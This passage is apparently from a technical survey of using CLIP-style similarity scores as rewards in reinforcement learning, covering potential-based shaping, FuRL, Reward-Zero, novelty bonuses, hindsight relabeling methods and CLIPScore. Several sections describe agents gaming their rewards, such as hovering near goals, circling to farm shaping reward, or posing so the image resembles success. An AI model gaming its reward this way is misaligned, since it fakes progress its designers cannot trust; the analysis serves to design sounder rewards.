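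*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves a general version of this result. If entering the goal earns nothing and ends all further reward, an agent always earns less by entering it than by hovering at a rewarded state next to it. *Dejavu* (2025), which rewards a robot for matching frames from similar past runs, notes that the robot can find a similar pose and stay there, "vibrating in place". Its reward therefore distinguishes movement towards the target frame from idling near it. Removing the similarity terms lowered the average success rate.

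Rewarding only movement towards the goal can also fail. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. If each step towards the goal earns an extra 3 and steps back carry no extra penalty, a step forward and a step back together earn 1, so the bicycle can collect reward indefinitely by repeating them. The slides cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle with this kind of reward rode in circles around its starting point.

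### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids these problems. A function $\Phi$, called the potential, assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its reward becomes

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains potential on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_N$, every state in between contributes $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on arrival and $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on departure. These terms cancel, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out, and the return becomes

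$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because $s_0$ is set before the agent acts. If the potential of the final state is zero, every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument works for single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates it with the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value available in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

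$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the task with the new reward, and its solution is $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. In each state, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless more is known about the task, any change to the reward other than this shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy the best one.

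For the drawer, the potential can be the weighted similarity score, set to zero in the goal state because the run ends there. The table gives the returns from the near state.

| Reward | Hover forever | Finish at once |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 |
| Score added at every step, $w$ = 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.015 |
| Score as potential, $w$ = 0.05 | −0.0145 | 0.9855 |
| Score as potential, $w$ = 1 | −0.29 | 0.71 |

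When the score is used as a potential, finishing is worth exactly 1 more than hovering at either weight, as it is with the task reward alone. The agent still gets guidance, because at a weight of 1, moving from the start state to the near state earns 0.99 × 0.29 − 0.22, or about 0.067, and moving back loses about 0.072.

It is easy to forget to set the final potential to zero, because CLIP scores the last frame like any other. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. A time limit creates the same problem, since any state can then be the last one, unless the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption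 and still counts the estimated value of the last state.

The proof also requires the potential to depend only on the state. MineCLIP scores 16 frames at once, so the state would have to include those frames.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Keeping the best policy the same does not ensure that the agent will find it. MineCLIP's Delta reward, the change in the goal's probability from one step to the next, is almost potential-based, but it omits the discount factor $\gamma$ and does not set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Agents never learned to hunt a cow with the Delta reward, although they did with the Direct reward.

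One possible reason is that differences between neighbouring frames are small and noisy. If the drawer's score rises from 0.22 to 0.29 over 50 steps, the average gain per step is 0.0014, and a moving shadow could easily change the score by 0.01. These disturbances cancel over a run, but the critic has to learn that from many examples.

The constant part of the cosine can also slow learning. At a weight of 10, the near state has a potential of 2.9, so the step that opens the drawer earns 1 − 2.9 = −1.9, while staying put earns −0.029 per step. Finishing is still better in the long run, but an agent with a poorly trained critic learns mainly from the large immediate penalty. Subtracting 0.22 from the score in every state except the goal lowers the near state's potential to 0.7, so the final step earns 0.3.

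These practical difficulties may help explain why roboticists have mostly kept to ordinary reward shaping, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports, even though theory favours potential-based shaping.

### FuRL: correcting the score and switching agents

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, add the score at every step but try to make it more accurate during training. They first plotted the score along an expert run in which a robot arm presses a button. It reflected parts of the task but did not rise steadily as the arm progressed. A half-trained policy that never succeeded also sometimes reached states that scored as high as the expert's finished task.

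They then trained policies with the similarity reward on Metaworld, the tabletop simulator described earlier. When told to close a window, the arm moved near the window but never touched the handle. When told to open a door, it moved to where the gripper would be after the door had opened, again without touching the handle. The camera image then resembled part of a successful outcome, although the door was still shut. Fu and colleagues call this problem reward misalignment.

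FuRL keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small two-layer network on top of the image embedding and another on top of the text embedding. The cosine between their outputs is the new score $S$. To train the networks, the program compares a frame $o^+$ that should score higher with a frame $o^-$ that should score lower:

$$\ell(o^+,o^-)=\max\big(0,\ S(o^-)-S(o^+)+0.1\big)$$

The loss is zero only if the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher than the other. If the better frame scores 0.30 and the other scores 0.28, the loss is 0.08. A frame from a successful run counts as better than one from a failed run, and within a successful run, a frame counts as better than the one ten steps earlier. Before the first success, the program ranks frames from failed runs by how close their image embeddings are to a goal image's embedding, if there is one.

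These comparisons take their labels from the task reward, so nobody has to label frames by hand. But the labels are crude, because the opening frames of successful and failed runs may look identical, and the networks cannot satisfy the loss for those pairs.

The main comparisons can be made only after the agent has succeeded, and a misleading similarity score can prevent it from succeeding. FuRL therefore adds a second agent that learns from the task reward alone. At the start of each run, the program picks 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the two agents take turns controlling the arm for that many steps. Both learn from all the data. The second agent has no incentive to stay where the similarity score is misleadingly high, and it also starts its turns from places the first agent has reached. Once the runs have produced 2,500 frames from successes, only the agent with the similarity reward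 continues.

The table gives success rates on ten Metaworld tasks with fixed goal positions, after a million steps and over five seeds. The encoder was LIV, the CLIP model trained on kitchen videos. "Two agents" means the program switched between agents and used the LIV score without correcting it.

| Task | Task reward only | Plus raw LIV score | Two agents | FuRL without goal image | FuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
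| Press a button from above | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and place a puck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push a puck to a goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
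| Close a window | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 37% | 28% | 54% | 70% | 76% |

Agents trained with the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, which omits the task reward, scored 0% on every task, even on closing a drawer.

Adding the raw LIV score lowered the average from 37% to 28%, but this is weak evidence of harm in general. Each task has five seeds that either pass or fail, so one seed changes a task's result by 20 points. Five seeds can't produce the 50% reported for opening a door, so that entry may come from a different number of runs. With ordinary CLIP in place of LIV, adding the raw score gave 38%, about the same as the 37% without it, and FuRL reached 70%.

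Switching between agents produced the largest single gain, from 28% to 54%. Correcting the score added 16 points and the goal image another 6. This fits the design of the reward. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from the task reward at every step, so a step without success gets −1 from the task and at most 0.05 from the similarity score. Hovering therefore cannot earn more reward than finishing. Agents with the raw score still got stuck because they had never reached the success that would have taught them to leave. Potential-based shaping would not have guaranteed that they reached it.

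When the goal position changed from run to run, the advantage was smaller. The success rate was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with two agents and the raw score, and 64.6% with FuRL. Success at pushing the puck fell from 80% to 6%. The agent had learned to push the object without grasping it, which is less reliable over longer distances, and the arm sometimes hid the object or the goal from the camera. No method learned to insert a peg or to pick up a puck and place it, tasks that require a grasp followed by a second movement.

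The agents' performance depended partly on the text of the instruction. When Fu and colleagues replaced the instruction with the word "None" on two tasks, agents usually performed poorly. More detailed instructions, such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", helped agents learn faster.

### Reward-Zero: a potential with a penalty for standing still

*Reward-Zero* leaves CLIP unchanged and instead penalises any resemblance to the first frame of the run. With $x_0$ as the embedding of that frame, its potential is

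$$\Phi(s)=0.7\cos(x,g)-0.3\cos(x,x_0)$$

Its small benchmark, cited earlier for speed, also tests whether the potential rises as a task progresses. The benchmark uses four frames from each of six successful simulated runs, taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The runs cover five tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking a cube. The potential rose between consecutive frames in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 12 for the best captioning method, in which a small generative model describes the frame and a text encoder compares the description with the goal.

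Even 13 of 18 is modest, since a coin flip for each transition would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The potential rose throughout in only two of the six runs. One problem was that the objects were small. The peg in the insertion task was about 7 pixels wide in CLIP's input, small enough to fit inside a single patch.

The potential also rose between the first and last frame of all six runs, but the penalty on similarity to the first frame makes a rise easy to achieve. The first frame has a cosine of 1 with itself, so almost any change to the scene raises the potential. If the similarity to the first frame drops to 0.95, the gain of 0.015 outweighs a fall of 0.02 in the goal score. Knocking the cube off the table could therefore count as progress. The benchmark contains only successful runs, so it does not test for this error.

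For training, *Reward-Zero* turns the potential into a bonus:

$$R = r_{\text{base}}+\frac{\beta}{1+\exp\big(-k(\Phi_t-\tau)\big)}\big(1+\max(0,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})\big)$$

The base term $r_{\text{base}}$ is either the potential or its change since the last step. The fraction switches the bonus on near a threshold $\tau$ of 0.7, with a steepness $k$ of 10. The last bracket increases the bonus when the potential has just risen.

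The formula starts from a potential, but the bonus is not potential-based in the sense of Ng and colleagues, so their guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply. An agent above the threshold earns the bonus at every step, so it can gain reward by staying there. The last bracket also adds reward when the score rises but doesn't subtract any when it falls again.

The threshold of 0.7 also looks too high for CLIP. If the drawer's goal frame scores 0.30 on the prompt and has a cosine of 0.85 with the first frame, its potential is 0.21 − 0.255 = −0.045. The fraction is then about 0.0006 times $\beta$, so the completion bonus is almost zero even when the task is done. Even if the goal frame's cosine with the first frame were zero, the potential would be only 0.21. A threshold of 0.7 is more plausible for the paper's captioning version, which compares two texts. The CLIP version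 would need rescaled scores, and the paper doesn't describe any rescaling.

The value of $\beta$ is unclear too. The default is 0.5 in the description of the method but 0.1 in the experiment that varies $\beta$, where the reported results are better with 0.1 than with 0.05 or 0.2. With unscaled CLIP scores, all three values would change the completion bonus by less than 0.0001 per step. Either the program rescales the potential, or $\beta$ multiplies the whole added reward in that experiment, or the differences between the curves are mostly chance.

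The reinforcement learning results come from PPO runs in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target. Over two million steps, agents with the extra CLIP reward succeeded more often and had steadier learning curves than agents without it. But both groups also received a hand-written dense reward, so the runs do not test whether the extra reward helps when the task's own reward is sparse. The paper does not report the number of seeds. By default, the program computed the extra reward only once every 25 steps, even though CLIP is fast.

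### Rewarding what the encoder has not seen before

An encoder can also guide exploration without measuring how close the agent is to the goal. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adds a novelty bonus to the task reward and uses embeddings to measure novelty. An agent that seeks new images could watch television static forever, because every frame is a new pattern of pixels. A person would describe all the frames as a television with no signal, so an encoder trained on captions should give them similar embeddings.

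In their version of Never Give Up, an existing exploration method, the program stores the embeddings from the current run. The bonus grows with the distance between the new embedding and its nearest neighbours in that memory. Another version trains a small network $f$ to reproduce the output of a frozen encoder $h$, and the bonus for a frame $o$ is the error:

$$r^{\text{novel}}=\|f(o)-h(o)\|^2$$

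As the agent sees similar frames again, $f$ learns to predict them and the bonus shrinks.

To test whether the meaning of the language mattered or only its coarseness, Tam and colleagues first gave the agent perfect captions written by the simulator. They trained a captioning network and rewarded the agent for scenes the network captioned badly. In a control experiment, they reassigned the captions so that each went with images that shared random visual features, while keeping overall caption frequencies about the same. Agents in the control learned to lift objects, but grouping scenes coarsely was not enough for them to learn the harder tasks of placing and finding objects.

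Most environments don't provide captions as the simulator does, so the experiments also used frozen image encoders, including CLIP. In a simulated house where the only task reward was 1 for success, these encoders and their text counterparts made the Never Give Up agents 50–70% more sample-efficient at lifting and placing objects and 18–38% more efficient at finding a hidden toy. In a simulated city with no task reward, image embeddings doubled the area agents visited, and embeddings of the simulator's captions as much as tripled it. An encoder trained on ImageNet categories helped with lifting and placing but made finding the toy harder, which suggests that training on captions matters most in cluttered scenes.

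A novelty bonus does not depend on the goal prompt, so it does not reward false matches between image and sentence. However, it rewards the agent for seeking out any new object, even one irrelevant to the task. LAMP therefore combined novelty with a language reward during pretraining. Both bonuses are useful mainly until the agent has learned to succeed.

### Setting the weight and reducing it

If the program adds the score at every step, the weight has an upper limit. Suppose success pays 1 and ends the run, and $b$ is the highest score outside the goal. Hovering then earns at most $wb/(1-\gamma)$, so finishing is better from a state one step away if

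$$w<\frac{1-\gamma}{b}$$

For the drawer, the limit on the weight is 0.01/0.29, or about 0.034. Subtracting the start state's score of 0.22 lowers $b$ from 0.29 to 0.07 and raises the limit to about 0.14. If success is still 50 steps away, discounting reduces its value to about 0.61, and the limit falls in proportion.

Weights from published work are only a rough guide, because scores and success rewards vary in scale. DECKARD's 0.005, for example, fits only MineCLIP's scores. Fu and colleagues found that a weight well above their usual 0.05 generally gave poor results because errors in the score distracted the agent, while a small weight could make learning slower or less consistent. Comparing three or four weights, each about three times the last, is more informative than copying a published one.

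With potential-based shaping, the weight cannot change the best policy, so it can be larger. Klassen points out that the ideal potential equals the highest return available from each state, because the agent then has to look only one step ahead. This suggests scaling the similarity scores to match those returns. If the drawer takes 100 steps to open, the highest return available is about 0.37 at the start and 1 one step before success. Mapping scores of 0.22 and 0.29 to these values requires a weight of 9 and a constant shift. That weight also turns a random error of 0.01 into 0.09, so a noisy encoder needs a smaller weight or an average over several frames.

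FuRL keeps the weight on the similarity score fixed throughout training. When the score is added at every step, there is a good case for reducing its weight to zero once the agent succeeds regularly, because the agent can then learn the rest from the task reward, and errors in the score can only interfere. Lowering the weight after a set number of training steps is risky, since it may reach zero before the first success. Tying the weight to the success rate is safer, for example by keeping it constant until 10% of recent runs succeed and then lowering it steadily to zero at 80%. If the success rate collapses as the weight falls, the agent still depends on the score and needs a slower schedule.

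An algorithm that learns from stored experience needs the raw values, as it does with running normalization. The program should store the task reward and the similarity score separately and combine them at each update using the current weight.

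## Hindsight relabeling with image-text embeddings

When the task reward is sparse, an agent learns almost nothing from a failed run, and adding a similarity score to the reward can mislead it. After a run, hindsight relabeling instead replaces the original goal with something the agent did achieve, so the failed run becomes an example of success at another task.

### Changing the goal after the run

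Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method for robot arms in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Suppose an arm has to push a puck to point A and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the puck is there. If the puck ends up at point B instead, every reward in the run is −1, whatever the arm did. The program keeps this run and adds a copy with B as the goal and the rewards recomputed, so the copy ends in success. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching B can also help it reach A.

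The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal. With relabeling, robot arms learned to push, slide, and pick and place objects from rewards given only for success, while the same algorithm without relabeling failed.

Relabeling is harder when goals are written instructions. The puck's final position is itself a possible goal, but *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) points out that there is no obvious way to convert a state into an instruction that it fulfils. Many states also fulfil no instruction worth learning. Before CLIP, *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took its hindsight instructions from a "language supervisor", which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

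A contrastive encoder offers two ways around the problem. STEVE-1 uses the embedding of what the agent did as the goal, and gives the policy a text embedding only after training. DIAL searches a list of sentences for the ones closest to what happened.

### STEVE-1: future frames as goals

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) started from VPT, a model that had learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video. VPT predicts a player's next mouse and keyboard action but takes no instructions. To make it follow goals, *STEVE-1* used 54 million frames of recorded play, about a month's worth, which included the actions but no captions.

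The program picks a moment between 15 and 200 steps ahead in a recording and computes the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames that end there. This embedding becomes the goal for every step up to that moment. The program then picks another moment further on, so one training sequence contains several goals in turn. If a player chops down a tree at step 120, the policy learns to predict the actions of the first 120 steps given an embedding of a tree being chopped. The training loss is

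$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(a_t \mid o_{1\ldots t},\, z_{1\ldots t})$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, the $o$s are the frames so far and the $z$s are the goal embeddings. This is imitation, without any reward.

The method assumes that the player's actions led to the later frames, which becomes less likely the further ahead the goal is. Performance was best when goals were limited to around 200 steps ahead, or 10 seconds of play, and fell when Lifshitz and colleagues raised the limit much further.

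### From a sentence to a video embedding

The policy has only received video embeddings as goals, so a second network, called the prior, converts the text embedding of an instruction into a video embedding. The prior is a conditional variational autoencoder, a small generative network that can produce different outputs for the same input. This suits the task because many different clips fit an instruction like "chop a tree".

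The prior needs only a small number of captions. Lifshitz and colleagues labelled 2,000 clips by hand, which together show less than half an hour of play. They added 8,000 instructions written by GPT-3.5, then used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 sentences.

The automatic matches often showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. When given these clips as goals, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers fixed this by taking the embedding from eight steps later, when the block was more likely to be broken.

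Most of the language understanding seems to come from MineCLIP. The researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained the prior. The agent could still dig holes and collect dirt when told to, and its overall performance was only slightly worse.

### Guidance at run time

Even with a goal, the policy often ignored it and played as VPT normally would. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generation. During training, they removed the goal 10% of the time, so the same network also learned to act without one. At run time, the program computes the logits, the scores that determine each action's probability, both with and without the goal and combines them:

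$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\,f(\text{with goal}) - \lambda\,f(\text{without goal})$$

Suppose "attack" and "walk" have logits of 1 and 2 with the goal of chopping a tree, and 0 and 2 without it. Without guidance, the agent attacks 27% of the time. At $\lambda = 6$, the logits become 7 and 2, and the probability of attacking rises to over 99%. The formula favours attacking because the goal made it more likely, even though walking was the more likely action with or without the goal.

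Performance peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 5 to 7. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it.

### Results against VPT

In 2.5-minute runs, STEVE-1 with a relevant text instruction did far more of what the instruction described than VPT did on its own. The right-hand column compares STEVE-1 with an earlier version of VPT that accepted text.

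| Measure | Compared with VPT without instructions | Compared with VPT with text |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

The 75-fold difference partly reflects the choice of baseline, an agent that was not told to collect dirt and had little reason to. Text-conditioned VPT is a more informative comparison, and it had twice as much time. But Lifshitz and colleagues ran only ten episodes per instruction, and results varied greatly with the wording. "Get dirt" produced an average of 9.2 blocks, while a string of five similar phrases produced 26.7.

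For tasks that were hard to check in code, the researchers measured how close the agent's play came to the goal in MineCLIP's embedding space. This is a weak test on its own because the same encoder had supplied the goals, so they also reviewed the videos by hand. On 8 of 11 tasks, the agent succeeded most often when given that task as its goal. On the other three, it did related things, such as exploring instead of swimming.

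Ten-second goals worked poorly for longer tasks. The agent almost never succeeded when told directly to build a tower or craft wooden planks. When the researchers first told it to gather the materials, it built a tower in 50% of runs and made planks in 70%.

### ZSON: trained on pictures, tested on words

*ZSON* (Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) applied the same substitution to a robot that has to find objects in a simulated house. Before each run, the program takes a picture from a random viewpoint in the house and gives the robot the picture's CLIP embedding as its goal, rather than relabeling past runs. This requires no labels for rooms or objects, so the researchers could train in 800 scanned buildings. At test time, they replaced the picture's embedding with CLIP's text embedding of a word such as "sofa".

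The robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning, but the reward did not use CLIP's similarity score. The robot received 5 for stopping within a metre of the viewpoint and another 5 if it also faced within 25 degrees of the right direction. It received smaller rewards for getting closer and, near the goal, for turning the right way, and it lost 0.01 per step. The simulator supplied all the distances and angles.

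On the Gibson set of scanned buildings, the robot found the named object in 31.3% of runs, compared with 11.3% for *Zero Experience Required* (2022), an earlier method that also trained on image goals. Much of this lead came from a pretrained network for the robot's camera images and from more training buildings. When Majumdar and colleagues matched the earlier method on both, their robot's success rate fell to 15.3%. On another set, HM3D, their robot succeeded in 25.5% of runs, compared with 32.8% for a robot trained on 40,000 human demonstrations of the task.

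Success with image goals was a poor predictor of success with word goals. Increasing the number of training buildings from 72 to 800 lowered success at finding the place shown in a picture by 0.9 points but raised success at finding a named object by 6.6 points. The researchers also chose which policy checkpoint to report by its success on the object task. This required labelled objects and probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new buildings.

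### What the modality gap does to a policy

The gap between image and text embeddings does little harm to a similarity reward because it mostly adds a constant to every score. A policy that takes the embedding as an input is more vulnerable to the gap. STEVE-1's policy multiplies the goal embedding $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to its representation of each frame. If a text embedding equals the matching video embedding plus a shift $\delta$, the policy receives an extra $W\delta$ at every step, which it was not trained to ignore.

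The shift from image embeddings to text embeddings can be larger than the differences between goals. CLIP typically gives two unrelated photographs a higher cosine similarity than a photograph and its own caption. For a policy trained on image embeddings, the text "a red mug" may therefore be less similar to a picture of a red mug than a picture of a bus is.

STEVE-1's prior is one remedy. Lifshitz and colleagues compared it with policies that received MineCLIP's text embeddings directly and were trained on labelled clips, either alone or mixed with video goals. Training only on video goals and converting the text with the prior could outperform both. The agent still often did better with a video goal than with a sentence. The researchers suggest that the prior may miss part of the sentence's meaning, but also that a clip specifies the behaviour more precisely.

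*Zero Experience Required* trains a separate encoder to place object names near matching pictures in the policy's own goal space. This took 14,000 labelled images, and the robot can only look for objects whose names the encoder was trained on. ZSON uses CLIP's text embeddings without correcting for the gap between them and image embeddings. Its success shows that a policy can tolerate this gap, but Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether closing it would help.

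A cheaper correction moves every text embedding by the difference between the two averages:

$$y' = y - \mu_{\text{text}} + \mu_{\text{image}}$$

*I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) identifies a constant shift between image and text embeddings as a major source of the modality gap. *TextME* (2026) subtracts from each embedding the average for its modality, which it estimates from images and texts that need not be paired. Newer encoders still need some correction. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) finds a substantial gap in SigLIP 2 and uses the modality averages to reduce it.

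Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings during training, so that the network learns to handle inputs some distance from the ones it was trained on. *Mining Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment for Zero-Shot Captioning via Text-Only Training* (2024) supports this by finding that differences between image and text embeddings average close to zero and look roughly Gaussian. But it pools all the coordinates, so a constant shift of +0.1 in one coordinate and −0.1 in another would cancel out. Subtracting the average image and text embeddings first and then adding noise would address both the constant shifts and the random variation.

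These corrections come from captioning and similar tasks, so a programmer should test them on the policy itself by giving it the same goals as images and as text. Training on text from the start avoids the problem if there are enough labels. *BAKU* (2024), a policy for many robot tasks, performed about equally well whether its goal was text, a final image or an image from 30 to 50 steps ahead.

### DIAL: new instructions for old recordings

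In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to write labels for a text-conditioned policy. They had 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot in an office kitchen, each labeled with one of 551 standard commands. A command such as "pick apple" omits much of what the recording shows, such as that the apple was the one on the right.

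The DIAL method began with 2,800 recordings, each with two descriptions written by people who had seen only its first and last frames. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these recordings and their descriptions. A small network combined the embeddings of the two frames into one vector, and the usual contrastive loss trained the model to match that vector to the description.

The program then compared every recording with 18,719 candidate sentences, some from the human descriptions and some from GPT-3. A softmax turned the cosine similarities into probabilities, and the program kept each sentence with a probability of at least 0.2, so a recording could gain between zero and five new instructions. This produced 38,516 new labels, and a policy learned to imitate the recordings under both their old and new instructions.

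On 60 instructions absent from the training data, success rose from 42.5% to 60.0%. The paper's figure of "over 41%" is the relative gain. Each policy made 80 attempts, so the difference of 17.5 points has a standard error of about 8. An improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain. The gain was largest for instructions about position, such as "knock down the right soda", where success rose from 46% to 68%. For skills missing from the original commands, success rose from 15.4% to 30.8%, which is consistent with an increase from 2 to 4 successes in 13 attempts.

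When the researchers made new instructions without using the recordings, by swapping in synonyms, asking GPT-3 for alternatives or adding noise to the text embeddings, success fell to between 27.5% and 33.8%.

DIAL worked even though people judged only 68.8% of its labels accurate. But keeping the ten closest sentences for every recording gave 800,000 labels, 57% of them accurate, and the success rate fell to 35.0%, lower than with no new labels. Raising the threshold to 0.3 gave 17,013 labels, 76% of them accurate, and a success rate of 56.3%, too close to DIAL's 60.0% to distinguish in 80 attempts.

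### Where the similarity score enters

None of the three methods pays the agent for a high similarity score, unlike the phone and household agents described earlier.

| Method | Use of the embeddings | How the policy learns | Similarity as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Future frames serve as the goal | Imitation | No |
| DIAL | Cosine selects instructions for recordings | Imitation | No |
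| ZSON | A picture serves as the goal | Reinforcement learning, rewarded for distance and direction | No |
| Baumli and colleagues | Cosine, after a softmax, decides success | Reinforcement learning | Yes |

Imitation limits the damage from a bad score. If CLIP wrongly labels a recording "open the drawer", the policy learns from one bad example, but training doesn't push it towards other behaviour that CLIP would mislabel in the same way. However, the policy depends on what the recordings contain. Xiao and colleagues report that DIAL sometimes failed on tasks that may have required new motor skills.

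### Relabeling while the agent is still learning

When relabeling is done during reinforcement learning, the agent produces new recordings itself. Recent work has used generative models to describe what happened in these recordings. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take images and an instruction and output movements. Their learning algorithm, GRPO, runs the policy several times on one instruction and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If all eight runs in a group fail, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

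When most runs in a group fail, Qwen3-VL, a generative vision-language model, describes what the robot accomplished in one of the failed runs, such as putting the tape in the bowl instead of the green container, or reports that nothing meaningful happened. It then scores every run in the group against the new instruction as 0, 0.5 or 1. If two of the eight runs put the tape in the bowl and score 1 while the others score 0, the normalized rewards are about +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the rest, which gives the policy a signal to learn from.

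The robot took these actions under a different instruction, so the relabeled data needs a correction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then weights each step by the product of these ratios over all steps so far. The median product was about $2\times10^{-12}$, which would give most of the data almost no weight. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94, and accept a small bias.

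On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 practice runs, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the runs. It also outperformed GRPO with Robometer's progress reward, presumably because a progress reward has little to measure when the robot rarely makes progress on the original task.

A contrastive encoder could choose the new instruction from a list in the same loop, using a fraction of the compute. Xiao and colleagues suggest a reinforcement learning version of DIAL as future work. However, labelling errors could reinforce themselves. If the encoder labels an arm hovering beside a drawer "open the drawer", the policy learns to hover when given that instruction, and the encoder then labels the new runs as successes too. Xu and colleagues found that the gains shrank when they removed the model's option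 to reject a run or return "unsure". A contrastive version would need an equivalent, such as a minimum raw cosine as well as DIAL's minimum probability, because a softmax only measures how well an instruction fits relative to the others on the list.

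## CLIP score as a reward for writing captions and generating images

A model that writes captions or generates images produces the text or image being scored, so it can change any word or pixel to raise the score, whereas a robot arm can change the camera image only by moving.

Some of the earlier problems are smaller when CLIP score is the reward for writing captions or generating images. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so the domain gap is usually narrow. The model also gets its score only once, when the caption or image is complete, so it cannot collect reward by staying near the goal. But a generator can produce far more pictures than a humanoid can produce poses, which leaves more room for pictures that score well for the wrong reasons. A program can rarely check whether a picture is good, so researchers mostly judge the results with other learned scores.

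### CLIPScore

For a caption writer, the state is the photograph plus the words so far, and each action adds a word. The episode ends with the caption. The reward is often CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues defined as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v) = 2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big)$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the caption and $v$ that of the image. They chose 2.5 to stretch the usual range of cosines, about 0 to 0.4, to a range of 0 to 1. They also put "A photo depicts" before every caption, which slightly improved the agreement with human ratings. COCO's average cosine of 0.305 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.76. Because negative cosines hardly ever occur, the formula almost never changes which of two captions scores higher.

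In one test, experts had rated captions from 1 to 4. CLIPScore, which needs no reference captions, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.44 for CIDEr, a standard measure that counts the phrases a caption shares with human-written references.

CLIPScore is much better at catching errors than at ranking correct captions. When one human-written caption was right and the other wrong, it matched the raters' majority choice on 99.3% of pairs. When both were right, it matched on 56.5%, compared with 50% by chance. The raters had seen a reference caption instead of the picture, which may have put CLIPScore at a disadvantage. Still, once a captioner writes correct captions, it can improve only by choosing better ones among them, and CLIPScore is weakest at that comparison.

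### Training a captioner against its own captions

Reference captions usually name the most prominent objects, so a captioner that imitates them tends to write correct but generic sentences. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner on COCO's reference captions for 15 epochs, then for another 25 with CLIPScore as the reward.

They used self-critical training, which compares two captions that the model writes for the same photograph $I$. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word each time. Beam search keeps five promising partial captions and returns the best complete one. The gradient is

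$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] \approx \big(R(I,\hat c_{\text{beam}})-R(I,\hat c_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat c_{\text{beam}}\mid I)$$

If the beam-search caption scores 0.80 and the greedy one 0.76, the difference is +0.04, so the update makes every word of the beam-search caption more probable. If the beam-search caption scores 0.72 instead, the update makes its words less probable. Subtracting the greedy caption's score cancels the large constant in both scores, so the method needs no critic.

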